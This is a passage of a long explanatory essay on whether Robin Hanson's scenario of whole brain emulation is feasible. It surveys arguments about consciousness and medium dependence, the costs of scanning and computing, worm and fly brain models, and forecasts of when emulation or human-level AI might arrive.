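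Whether the storm is a fair comparison depends on whether thinking is more like raining, which a simulation doesn't actually do, or like adding, which a simulated calculator does. *Duplicating the Brain* notes that philosophers often distinguish simulating a thing from duplicating it but have rarely explained the distinction in detail. Engineers are now building devices that imitate even the signal processing in a neuron's branches, and it is no longer obvious whether these devices simulate that processing or duplicate it. The distinction hardly matters to an employer, because a simulated lawyer would still produce a usable letter.

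Mandelbaum divides theories of consciousness into two kinds. In the first, a mental state is conscious because of its role in the mind: another thought is about it, or many parts of the mind can use it. An emulation could have states like these. The second is the biological theory, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block, that consciousness needs the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery.

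One argument for the biological theory relies on an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. When asked to name as many as they can remember, they report three or four. But if a cue picks out one row just after the letters vanish, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever row it is. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve but could use only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for use. Other researchers dispute this reading because people could have reported any of the letters if given the right cue, so in a sense all of them were briefly available.

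Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. It identifies consciousness with a kind of physical cause and effect, measured by phi, which is roughly how far a system's causal structure as a whole exceeds that of its separate parts. Two machines can run the same program and have very different values of phi. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* explains that the theory implies standard computers lack the necessary structure. Under the theory, an emulation on such a computer could match a brain signal for signal and feel nothing, but a machine whose physical connections resembled the brain's could be conscious.

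Views that tie consciousness to a particular material can also allow for artificial minds. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) observes that even someone who thinks consciousness requires carbon chemistry can accept that artificial carbon-based systems could have minds.

The best-known argument that silicon could support consciousness comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that send and receive exactly the same signals. She behaves the same throughout and keeps saying that she is conscious. It seems absurd that replacing one particular neuron would switch her experience off, and almost as strange that her experience would fade without her noticing. Chalmers therefore concludes that her experience would stay the same.

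*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* is a blog post whose author's confidence that consciousness is a program fell from about 80 to about 30 per cent. It gives two replies. The first, from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, is that anyone who doubts that a silicon person is conscious already distrusts what she says about her experience, and can distrust a half-silicon person for the same reason. The second is that the chips may be impossible to build. Neurons exchange chemicals as well as electrical pulses, so each chip would have to detect, process and release those chemicals, and a device that did all of this correctly might itself be a neuron.

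Schwitzgebel's point also limits what a working emulation could prove. Sandberg and Bostrom say enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realisability. It would persuade many people, but an accurate emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not it was, so a determined sceptic could discount everything it said. The blog post ends with the fear that people will fill the universe with simulations they wrongly believe are conscious.

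Mandelbaum suggests that a lack of consciousness might also make an emulation useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it wouldn't do any work. Many theories also say that a creature without desires can't have beliefs. Uploads without feelings might then be "giant calculators" that nobody knows how to motivate.

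This follows only if the model omits something that drives behaviour. An emulation without dopamine might well sit idle, but that would be because its neurons received the wrong signals. If every neuron fires as it would have in the original, the emulation sends the same commands to its hands and mouth, and gets up and goes to work. Mandelbaum could say, perhaps rightly, that it doesn't really want to go, but it would still do the work. An employer also couldn't easily remove consciousness and keep the rest. When a reader of Caplan's review on Econlib suggested doing so, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that can be cut out without damaging anything else.

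### Is thinking tied to living cells?

A computer that could do everything a brain does might still need an impractically large amount of energy. In the 2026 paper *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to what is possible in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for everything the system is known to do and people could feasibly run that description in a fundamentally different material. For the brain, she considers only cognitive functions.

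She thinks no description of the brain passes both tests. Today's artificial neural networks pass the first but not the second, because they leave out most of the brain's chemistry. A description that included the relevant molecules might pass the second but would take too much computing power to run.

Chirimuuta's main reason for expecting this is evolutionary. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy, and she argues that they must have exploited whatever chemistry cells already had. Signalling with one arm shows the tradeoff this involves. A digital code that uses two positions, up and down, conveys one bit. An analogue code that uses every angle the other person can tell apart conveys far more, but it depends on how arms move, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. On her view, a system whose functions moved easily to silicon would be wasting most of what its cells could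 do.

Other philosophers disagree. Gualtiero Piccinini points to artificial networks that reproduce some of what the visual system does. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues from this kind of success that at least part of the brain's cognitive machinery follows rules and could work in different media, which makes it computational. Chirimuuta answers that scientific models succeed by leaving things out, so the success of a partial model doesn't show that what it omits doesn't matter. She concedes that neuroscientists haven't settled how much they can leave out, and cites a highly simplified model of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

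Her evolutionary argument shows that silicon would probably be less efficient than cells, but not how much less. The size of the gap matters because an emulation only has to cost less than a worker. A brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about two megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $50,000 a year buys a constant supply of about 57 kilowatts, over 3,000 times what a brain uses. Leaving aside the price of the hardware, an emulation could therefore be 3,000 times less efficient than a brain and still compete with someone who earns $50,000. If it were a billion times less efficient, Hanson's scenario would fail.

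Chirimuuta acknowledges that someone still has to estimate how much computing the chemistry would take, and that the limit could be today's energy supply or resources on a cosmic scale. Her second test is also stricter than an employer's would be, because it concerns machines with the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that digital systems may have an alien intelligence.

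### Would it be the same person?

Some people want emulation as a way to survive death. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a person is a pattern, and that the atoms carrying it don't matter because the body replaces them anyway. Shores doubts that an emulation would preserve the pattern. He compares the brain to a slot machine, whose most important property is unpredictability. A copy that always gave the same results as the original would make the original predictable, but one that produced its own random results would soon have a different history. If the brain's noise is as wild as he thinks, an emulation and its original could become very different.

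Mandelbaum raises a different doubt. He expects a connectome to leave out traits, such as being energetic or calm, that people see as part of who they are. If a lively person's upload turned out sickly and sluggish, it is hard to see how she would have survived. A model that included the chemistry could avoid this problem, but not the older puzzle about copies, which employers can ignore. Sandberg and Bostrom say that even an exact material duplicate of a brain might not count as the same person, so the puzzle isn't really about computers.

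### What each objection would block

An objection can fall under more than one heading. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of critics who say that standard neuroscience underrates the brain's complexity. They might mean that the computation is too hard for any digital machine to finish in a reasonable time, that the process has to be analogue, or that consciousness depends on physical properties that aren't part of any computation. The first problem would stop employers from using emulations, but the last would not.

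Wages and growth in Hanson's analysis depend on whether emulations can do the work and what they cost to run, so only the first and last columns of the table could undermine his economic predictions. The middle columns matter for deciding whose lives the analysis should focus on. In a review on Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind, because he treats ems as humanity's descendants and says little about the biological humans living alongside them. That choice is hard to defend if ems feel nothing, however accurate the wage figures are.

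| Objection, if correct | Human-like behaviour | Consciousness | Personal survival | Cheap computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-physical mind moves neurons by no discoverable rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Irrelevant |
| Thought is uncomputable (Penrose) | Blocked, at least for work that needs insight | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Irrelevant |
| Analogue signals or wild noise matter (Shores) | Not blocked if digital noise is good enough | Might differ | In doubt, since copies drift apart | Somewhat dearer |
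| Detail matters all the way down to atoms | Blocked only by cost | Blocked only by cost | In doubt if scans cannot capture enough | Blocked |
| Wiring alone omits the chemistry (Mandelbaum) | Blocked for a bare connectome | Blocked for a bare connectome | Blocked for a bare connectome | Dearer once the chemistry is included |
| Nobody can model the parts before understanding the whole (Feinberg, as Shores reads him) | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Not blocked |
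| Programs cannot produce minds (Searle), or consciousness needs biology (Block) | Not blocked | Blocked on any computer | Blocked if survival requires consciousness | Not blocked |
| Consciousness needs the right physical causes (integrated information theory) | Not blocked | Blocked on standard computers | Blocked there if survival requires consciousness | Not blocked |
| Thinking is practically tied to living cells (Chirimuuta) | Blocked only by cost | Blocked at least by cost | Blocked at least by cost | Blocked |
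| A copy is not the original | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |

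## Can it be done in practice, and by when?

Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists published in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that, since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, researchers have become able to record far more neurons at once, map wiring far more cheaply and run much larger simulations. But no team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time, and none of the brain models rated in the report did well on all ten features.

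Progress falls off steeply as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half | About half the neurons, steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80 per cent, roughly once a second | Single circuits and reflexes |
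| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands; the whole brain only in less detail | Whole brain, tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth | Small samples, in patients | Whole brain, with mostly guessed wiring |

### Scanning

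An electron microscope can show every synapse, but technicians first have to cut the brain into slices about 30 nanometres thick. The images show shapes but very little chemistry, so two synapses with different receptor proteins can look the same even though they respond differently.

In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the sample up to about 20 times in each direction so that a light microscope can pick out the synapses. They can also add dyed antibodies that stick to particular proteins. The same scan can then record both the connections and those proteins, which partly answers Mandelbaum's complaint that a connectome leaves out the chemistry.

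The cost of mapping has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, against roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Most of the saving comes from software that traces each neuron through the images, so that people only have to correct its mistakes. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. The project that later mapped the whole fly brain needed 19 minutes of corrections per neuron.

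The mouse is the next big target. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a medical doctor and one of the report's authors, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. It put a mouse connectome at up to 17 years and $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough because of expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool from Google.

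The $100 million figure is a demanding forecast. At $100 per neuron, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, so the price has to fall about another seventyfold. Schons says PATHFINDER can check 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take over seven million hours. If those are hours of human work, $100 million would pay about $13 for each and leave nothing for imaging, so the barcodes would have to remove most of the checking. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the pieces of the expansion method have worked separately. One group has imaged tissue in enough detail to trace every neuron, and another has imaged whole mouse brains quickly, but at lower resolution.

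*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, gives estimates for a human brain. Its author is probably Damon Binder. The aggregator PulseAugur gives the author's user name as djbinder, and the forum profile under that name describes a physicist who works on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, which matches the life described in Random Lives' *Damon Binder*. The author discloses that he used the AI model Claude extensively for the writing and the calculations, and Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed figures. The estimates come from multiplying rough quantities, many of them taken from Zanichelli and colleagues, and are best read as orders of magnitude.

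The memo bases its electron microscopy estimate on a mouse brain scan that keeps 20 microscopes busy for four years. It describes this scan as already done, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution, and the figure closely resembles Wellcome's projection. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy is slower today. The best method took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so a human brain would need 900,000 microscope-years. Existing light-sheet microscopes collect data 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail. If they could capture the required detail at that speed, the total would drop to about 16,000 microscope-years, and the microscopes would cost about $4 billion.

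A human connectome depends on software that makes almost no mistakes, because correcting the tracing by hand would take far too long. Experts who worked on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years.

A price of several billion dollars per brain would rule out emulation as a consumer product, but it would hardly affect Hanson's economic analysis. His scenario requires scanning only a few hundred to a thousand people. If a firm runs a million copies of one person, a $4 billion scan adds $4,000 to the cost of each. The bigger danger is that a scan might miss something. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later discover that they needed to label another protein, they cannot scan the same brain again.

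### Models of worms and flies

There is still no convincing digital worm, although the worm's wiring diagram is 40 years old. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* mentions a common objection from sceptics, who ask why anyone should then expect a digital human. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress on the worm on a lack of other data. The first map combined pieces of several worms, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly a synapse acts or how a cell responds. Researchers could not switch individual worm neurons on with light until 2005, and they still struggle to follow neurons in an animal that bends as it crawls.

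This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the map was a smaller part of the job than many people had hoped. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi's team activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

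The most advanced digital worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons. The team divided each one into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and gave the neurons 14 types of ion channel, the pores that control a cell's voltage. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned values to the others according to their function. A program then adjusted the synapses until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together in much the same pattern as in recordings of real worms. Connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles, the model zigzags towards a chemical source as a worm does.

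The crawling is a real achievement, because the model senses its surroundings, moves, and senses the result. The match with recorded brain activity is weaker evidence, since the team tuned the synapses to produce it and many different settings might fit equally well. BAAIWorm performs only this one behaviour, cannot learn, and does not represent any particular worm. That last limitation matters even for such a simple animal, because between 40 and 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

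Some researchers train neural networks to predict the activity of the worm's neurons without modelling the biology. Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead, with each step lasting about 0.7 seconds. Based on how much their predictions improved with more data, they calculated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Their networks do not reproduce the causal processes inside the worm, so they would not count as emulations, but the calculation gives an idea of how much data a model needs when the worm's wiring does not constrain it.

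The fruit fly provides better evidence that wiring is useful. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from the fly connectome. (Philip Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report.) The model's neurons are very simple. Each adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

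The team could adjust only one number, a scaling factor applied to every synapse in the brain. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then simulated other tastes, touches to the antennae, and the silencing of particular neurons, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. The model also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding.

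The model had only one adjustable number, so it could hardly have been fitted to 164 separate results, and most of its success must come from the wiring. It also left out gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), neurons that fire spontaneously and any realistic effect of dopamine. Its success without them counts against the strongest version of the view that a connectome is useless without the chemistry. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied circuits in which a touch or a taste quickly leads to a movement. They provide little evidence about behaviour that depends on mood, hunger or memory, where the missing chemistry ought to matter most.

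The model also has no body. Other teams have built digital flies that walk and fly realistically, with about a hundred joint movements, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that their controllers are relatively simple. Vaxenburg and colleagues, for instance, trained an artificial neural network to imitate the paths of real flies. A digital fly may therefore look realistic on video more because of good physics and training than because of a copied brain. Connecting a brain model to such a body is a sensible next step, and another team has already used a connectome-based model of the visual system to help one digital fly follow another. An emulation succeeds if the copied wiring produces the movements, including ones that the builders did not train or tune it to make.

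### Learning and the update rules

In a living brain, the network changes as it runs. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new synapses form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. The rules for these changes, called update rules, are the critical uncertainty in the whole project, according to the memo.

The memo's author thinks that simulating the brain's millisecond-scale activity is probably tractable, because physiologists have tested the basic equations for decades. Most brain models simulate only this activity and keep long-term connection strengths fixed. A human emulation of this kind could react to what it saw but could not form lasting memories, and he expects it to behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. Shulman's scheme of running a copy on a short task and then deleting it would not avoid the problem,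 because even an hour's work requires remembering how the hour began.

To find the rules, researchers need to compare the same synapse in molecular detail before and after an experience. The microscopes that show this detail require dead tissue, so researchers can examine each synapse only once. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly but may not behave as they would in a brain. Recordings from living animals can't replace this comparison, because the usual method, which tracks calcium inside cells, is too slow to catch every signal in many types of neuron, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's chemical messengers.

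More powerful instruments may not solve this in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical constraints. For example, light scatters in deep tissue, and researchers cannot slice a living brain to avoid this. The team proposes learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and applying the result to larger brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise predicts that modellers of mammals will have to extrapolate from partial recordings. Nobody knows how well that will work. One difficulty is that many of the worm's neurons do not fire the sharp electrical pulses that human brains rely on.

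The direct approach is to grow human neurons, stimulate them in a known way, wait, then preserve them and measure what changed. The memo estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, much less than the scan. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the expansion microscopes would cost. The number needed depends on whether each type of neuron follows its own simple rule or the rules depend heavily on the surrounding cells, which the memo leaves open.

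Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rules from chemistry. At present this takes far more resources. Simulating ten seconds of a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits, took one model about 2,400 hours of processor time, and that model included only one of the chemical pathways involved in learning. But simulation has more room to improve than growing cells, which takes one to three months per batch regardless of the experimenters' skill.

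How accurate the rules must be depends on what the emulation is for. The memo's author points out that antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep change how people learn or feel, and infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble someone on long-term medication. Hanson used much the same fact to argue the opposite, since people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs. Hanson's point seems right for a short job, but he expects a typical emulation to have a subjective age of 50 or more, and the effects of a small error in how memories form could build up over decades of experience. The emulation might also drift into a state that no living brain can reach, and drug trials can't show what would happen then.

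Neuroscientists might have to work out the update rules only once, since most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, whereas each new brain would need its own scan. This favours Hanson's scenario, because working out the rules could delay the first emulation by decades but add almost nothing to the price of later ones.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The largest simulation so far shows how much simplification is still necessary. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to the Asimov Press essay, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, although MRI cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Even with these simplifications, simulating one minute of brain activity took two hours.

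The memo estimates the computing power a more realistic model would need, starting from a version by Zanichelli and colleagues in which each neuron has five compartments and the computer updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. That takes about 14 billion billion calculations per second, or roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for AI data centres. Almost all of this work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second and most synapses receive no signal at any given step. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the total calculation by a factor of 10 to 50.

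The limit is then memory. The chips have to store every synapse's current state, including what it needs for learning, which takes about 3.5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, an emulation needs around 40,000 H100s. The memo's central figure is 20,000, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The central estimate depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has shown to be possible. The savings from updating fewer synapses are also uncertain, because published tests used networks small enough to fit on one chip. But memory is getting denser. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer Nvidia chip with 288 gigabytes, and about 7,000 of those would hold the data that would take 20,000 H100s or slightly more in the memo's estimate.

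At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation around the clock costs about $350 million a year. The memo allows for running it at up to five times human speed on the same chips, which would lower the cost of an hour's thought to as little as $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much. If the price of the hardware halved every two and a half years, the two would cost the same in about 13 to 19 years. Hanson's full scenario, in which emulations undercut almost every worker, would take longer.

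Electricity alone would be a problem at present. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use 14 megawatts, over 800,000 times as much as a brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs nearly 300 times too much for an emulation to compete with someone who earns $50,000. Better chips could close this gap, so it does not confirm Chirimuuta's view that thinking is practically tied to living cells. But the estimate covers a mainly electrical model, and the gap could become enormously larger if an emulation also has to track the chemistry inside each synapse.

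The speed limit also casts doubt on another of Hanson's predictions. A simulated brain advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, they have only ten microseconds, which is too short for that calculation. At 100 times, the step lasts one microsecond, and a single message across the network would take all of it.

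Hanson expects emulations typically to run at 1,000 times human speed, which leaves a tenth of a microsecond. Adding more ordinary chips would not help much, because they would still have to wait for one another. He is writing about future hardware, perhaps built specially for emulations, so the memo does not refute him, but it does mean that cheap emulations could arrive long before fast ones. Wages could still fall in that case, but an emulation could not complete a working life in a month.

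### Dates, if emulation is possible

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) used a simulation to try to estimate when the first emulation might arrive. He assumed that emulation needs a good enough scanner, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer that some project can afford. The simulation picked a date for each at random from a range of plausible values, took the latest of the three as the date of the first emulation, and repeated this 100,000 times.

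For computing, each run drew a level of detail, centred on a detailed electrical model of neurons, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then extended past improvements in computing along an S-shaped curve until the budget could buy enough computing power. For scanning, the model assumed that serious work would begin within 30 years and then take ten years, give or take ten. The estimate for the neuroscience had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody can tell how hard an open scientific problem is before solving it.

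In the model runs where emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives between 2053 and 2080 in half of these runs, and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. An earlier version of the model, which used different data on computing, had a median of 2059.

The condition matters more than the five-year difference. Sandberg assumed that neuroscientists can solve the problem of interpreting a scan, but computers still never became powerful enough in 20 per cent of the runs in the later version and 51 per cent in the earlier one. If we count those failures, the chance of an emulation falls to 40 per cent by 2064 in the later version and to about 25 per cent by 2059 in the earlier one. Both figures have to be multiplied by the chance that emulation is possible.

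Hanson praised the attempt but objected to these failures. Under the S-shaped curve, the cost of computing falls to a permanent floor, which it nearly reaches by about 2040 in the version he discussed. The money available for a project, meanwhile, never grows. He could believe that progress in computing would slow, but not that it would soon stop for good and leave artificial computers far more expensive than brains, which evolution has hardly perfected.

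Hanson is right that the model has no good grounds for a permanent floor. Sandberg says the assumption is not obviously true, and the later version includes a test without it. Surprisingly, emulation then comes later, with a median of 2115, although eventual success becomes more likely. The date is later because a plain exponential curve follows the long-run trend in computing and gives less weight to the faster progress after 2000, so it takes longer to reach the power that an emulation needs. There is good reason to be suspicious of any single date, since changing the shape of one curve moves the median by half a century and Sandberg calls the inputs his own guesses.

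The obstacles also look different now. In the later version of Sandberg's model, computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of successful runs. But if the memo's figures are right, the largest budget he considered, $1 billion, could already rent enough chips to run an emulation for nearly three years. Researchers still lack the scan and the rules. MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, which publicises the 2025 report, lists as a key finding that data, not hardware or algorithms, is holding the field back.

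If computing is no longer the last obstacle, emulation may come with less warning, as Hanson also expects. If the update rules take until the 2060s to work out and computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, the first emulation would be cheap to run almost at once, and copies could multiply quickly. In Sandberg's model, there is never more than one emulation per million dollars at the start when computing is the last obstacle, but there are sometimes billions when neuroscience is.

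Schons gives the most specific recent forecast, which the memo quotes. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. His error bars allow for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which could push the human date close to 2100.

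The memo's author finds these dates reasonable but thinks Schons means a generic brain that cannot learn. Such an emulation would fall short of level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which includes learning, and well short of a copy of a particular person, which is what an employer would want. He may be underestimating Schons's ambitions, since the Asimov Press essay lists changes in wiring among the requirements for any viable emulation. If the memo's author is right, a useful worker would come later than the late 2040s even if everything else went well.

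The 2025 report says that experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation must model individual molecules, and that only experiments can settle the question. One of its authors came from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle. The institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* goes further than the evidence when it says that scientists now consider human emulation a matter of "when, not if". The institute thinks emulation is probably a few decades away.

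| Forecast | What arrives | Central date | Range given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, later version | First human emulation | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) | If it ever arrives |
| Sandberg, earlier data | First human emulation | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 (middle half) | If it ever arrives |
| Sandberg, no floor on computing costs | First human emulation | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 (middle half) | If it ever arrives |
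| Schons, mouse | First convincing mouse emulation | 2030s | Up to ten years later | If a brain of under a million neurons works first |
| Schons, human | First human emulation | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later | If a brain of under a million neurons works first |

All these dates assume that people continue to do most of the research. AI could speed up neuron tracing and experiment design, but Schons doubts that such gains would multiply through a long chain of steps, many of which depend on how fast tissue reacts or cells grow.

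The memo considers an extreme case in which AI far more capable than any human scientist already exists and money is plentiful. Working out the update rules would still take 3 to 12 months, because neurons have to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Testing the method on mice and then scanning a human brain would each take another 2 to 4 months. Since each step depends on the one before, the author thinks six months is very optimistic and more than a year is more likely, if the method works at all.

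## Will AI or another technology arrive first?

Even if emulation arrives on the earliest of these dates, Hanson's analysis is useful only if nothing else has transformed the economy by then. In 2016 he was fairly confident that emulation would come first. He said its exact date wasn't central, because ordinary AI would take longer still. He argued that, at past rates of progress, a typical branch of AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level.

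### Where the centuries came from

The range rests on an informal poll. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and nearly twenty years later he attended a conference in his old field, the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

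He kept asking people until 2017, and the answers varied a good deal. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, Wendy Hall less than 1 per cent for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie 20 per cent for language. Boi Faltings works on constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that follows every rule on a list, as in timetabling. He said machines had passed humans at it twenty years earlier.

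The result depends heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same method to a 2016 survey of AI experts. The estimated time to human-level AI was 36 years using all the answers, but 142 years using only those from people with at least twenty years in their subfield. The method also assumes a constant rate of progress, although 67 per cent of the people in that survey thought progress was speeding up. Hanson's own list includes several reports of recent acceleration, most of them from 2014 to 2016. In 2016, for example, Henry Kautz told him that language research had come 10 per cent of the way but had noticeably sped up in the previous five years. Neural networks took over much of the field during those years.

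Hanson also argued from history. In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left graduate school in physics to work on it. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says he was "quite wrong" and that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that anyone who doesn't know how far there is to go should doubt that the goal is five years away. That doubt is a reasonable starting point, but direct evidence about the current boom can outweigh it.

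### AI progress to late 2026

The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in a sentence. Human judges rated only 26.7 per cent of its descriptions as true. By July 2026, the best AI models could often complete programming tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). The length of task the best models could manage had been doubling about every four months.

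AI advanced fastest in mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asked its panel about FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having guessed that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In December 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally.

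It's hard to reconcile this with a steady 5 or 10 per cent every twenty years. Hanson could answer that he asked about many fields, and that mathematics is easy for machines because a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. That answer has some merit. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI systems running a real café and a real shop have improved only from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

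Hanson has also proposed his own measure, which is how much the world pays AI compared with what it pays people. He said this share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Todd puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, at $100 billion by July 2026. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so the share is still only about 0.1 per cent. But it is no longer rising slowly, as Wiblin calculates that over six months the two companies' revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

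So the argument from past rates has failed, because the rates changed. Emulation could still come first if AI stalls, but anyone who argues that it will must now give a reason to expect a stall. The early language models did not persuade Hanson that human-level AI was near. When GPT-3 was still in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 for it and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years. He counted emulations as one form that such AI might take, and thought them only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

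### Current forecasts and what they count

Most forecasters use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for human-level AI, but they define it differently.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is among those who expect AGI soon, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, after saying the previous December that it was five to ten years away. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few employees could pass that test, so software could transform the economy before it met his definition. He says today's systems still lack continual learning,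 dependable memory and consistent reasoning.

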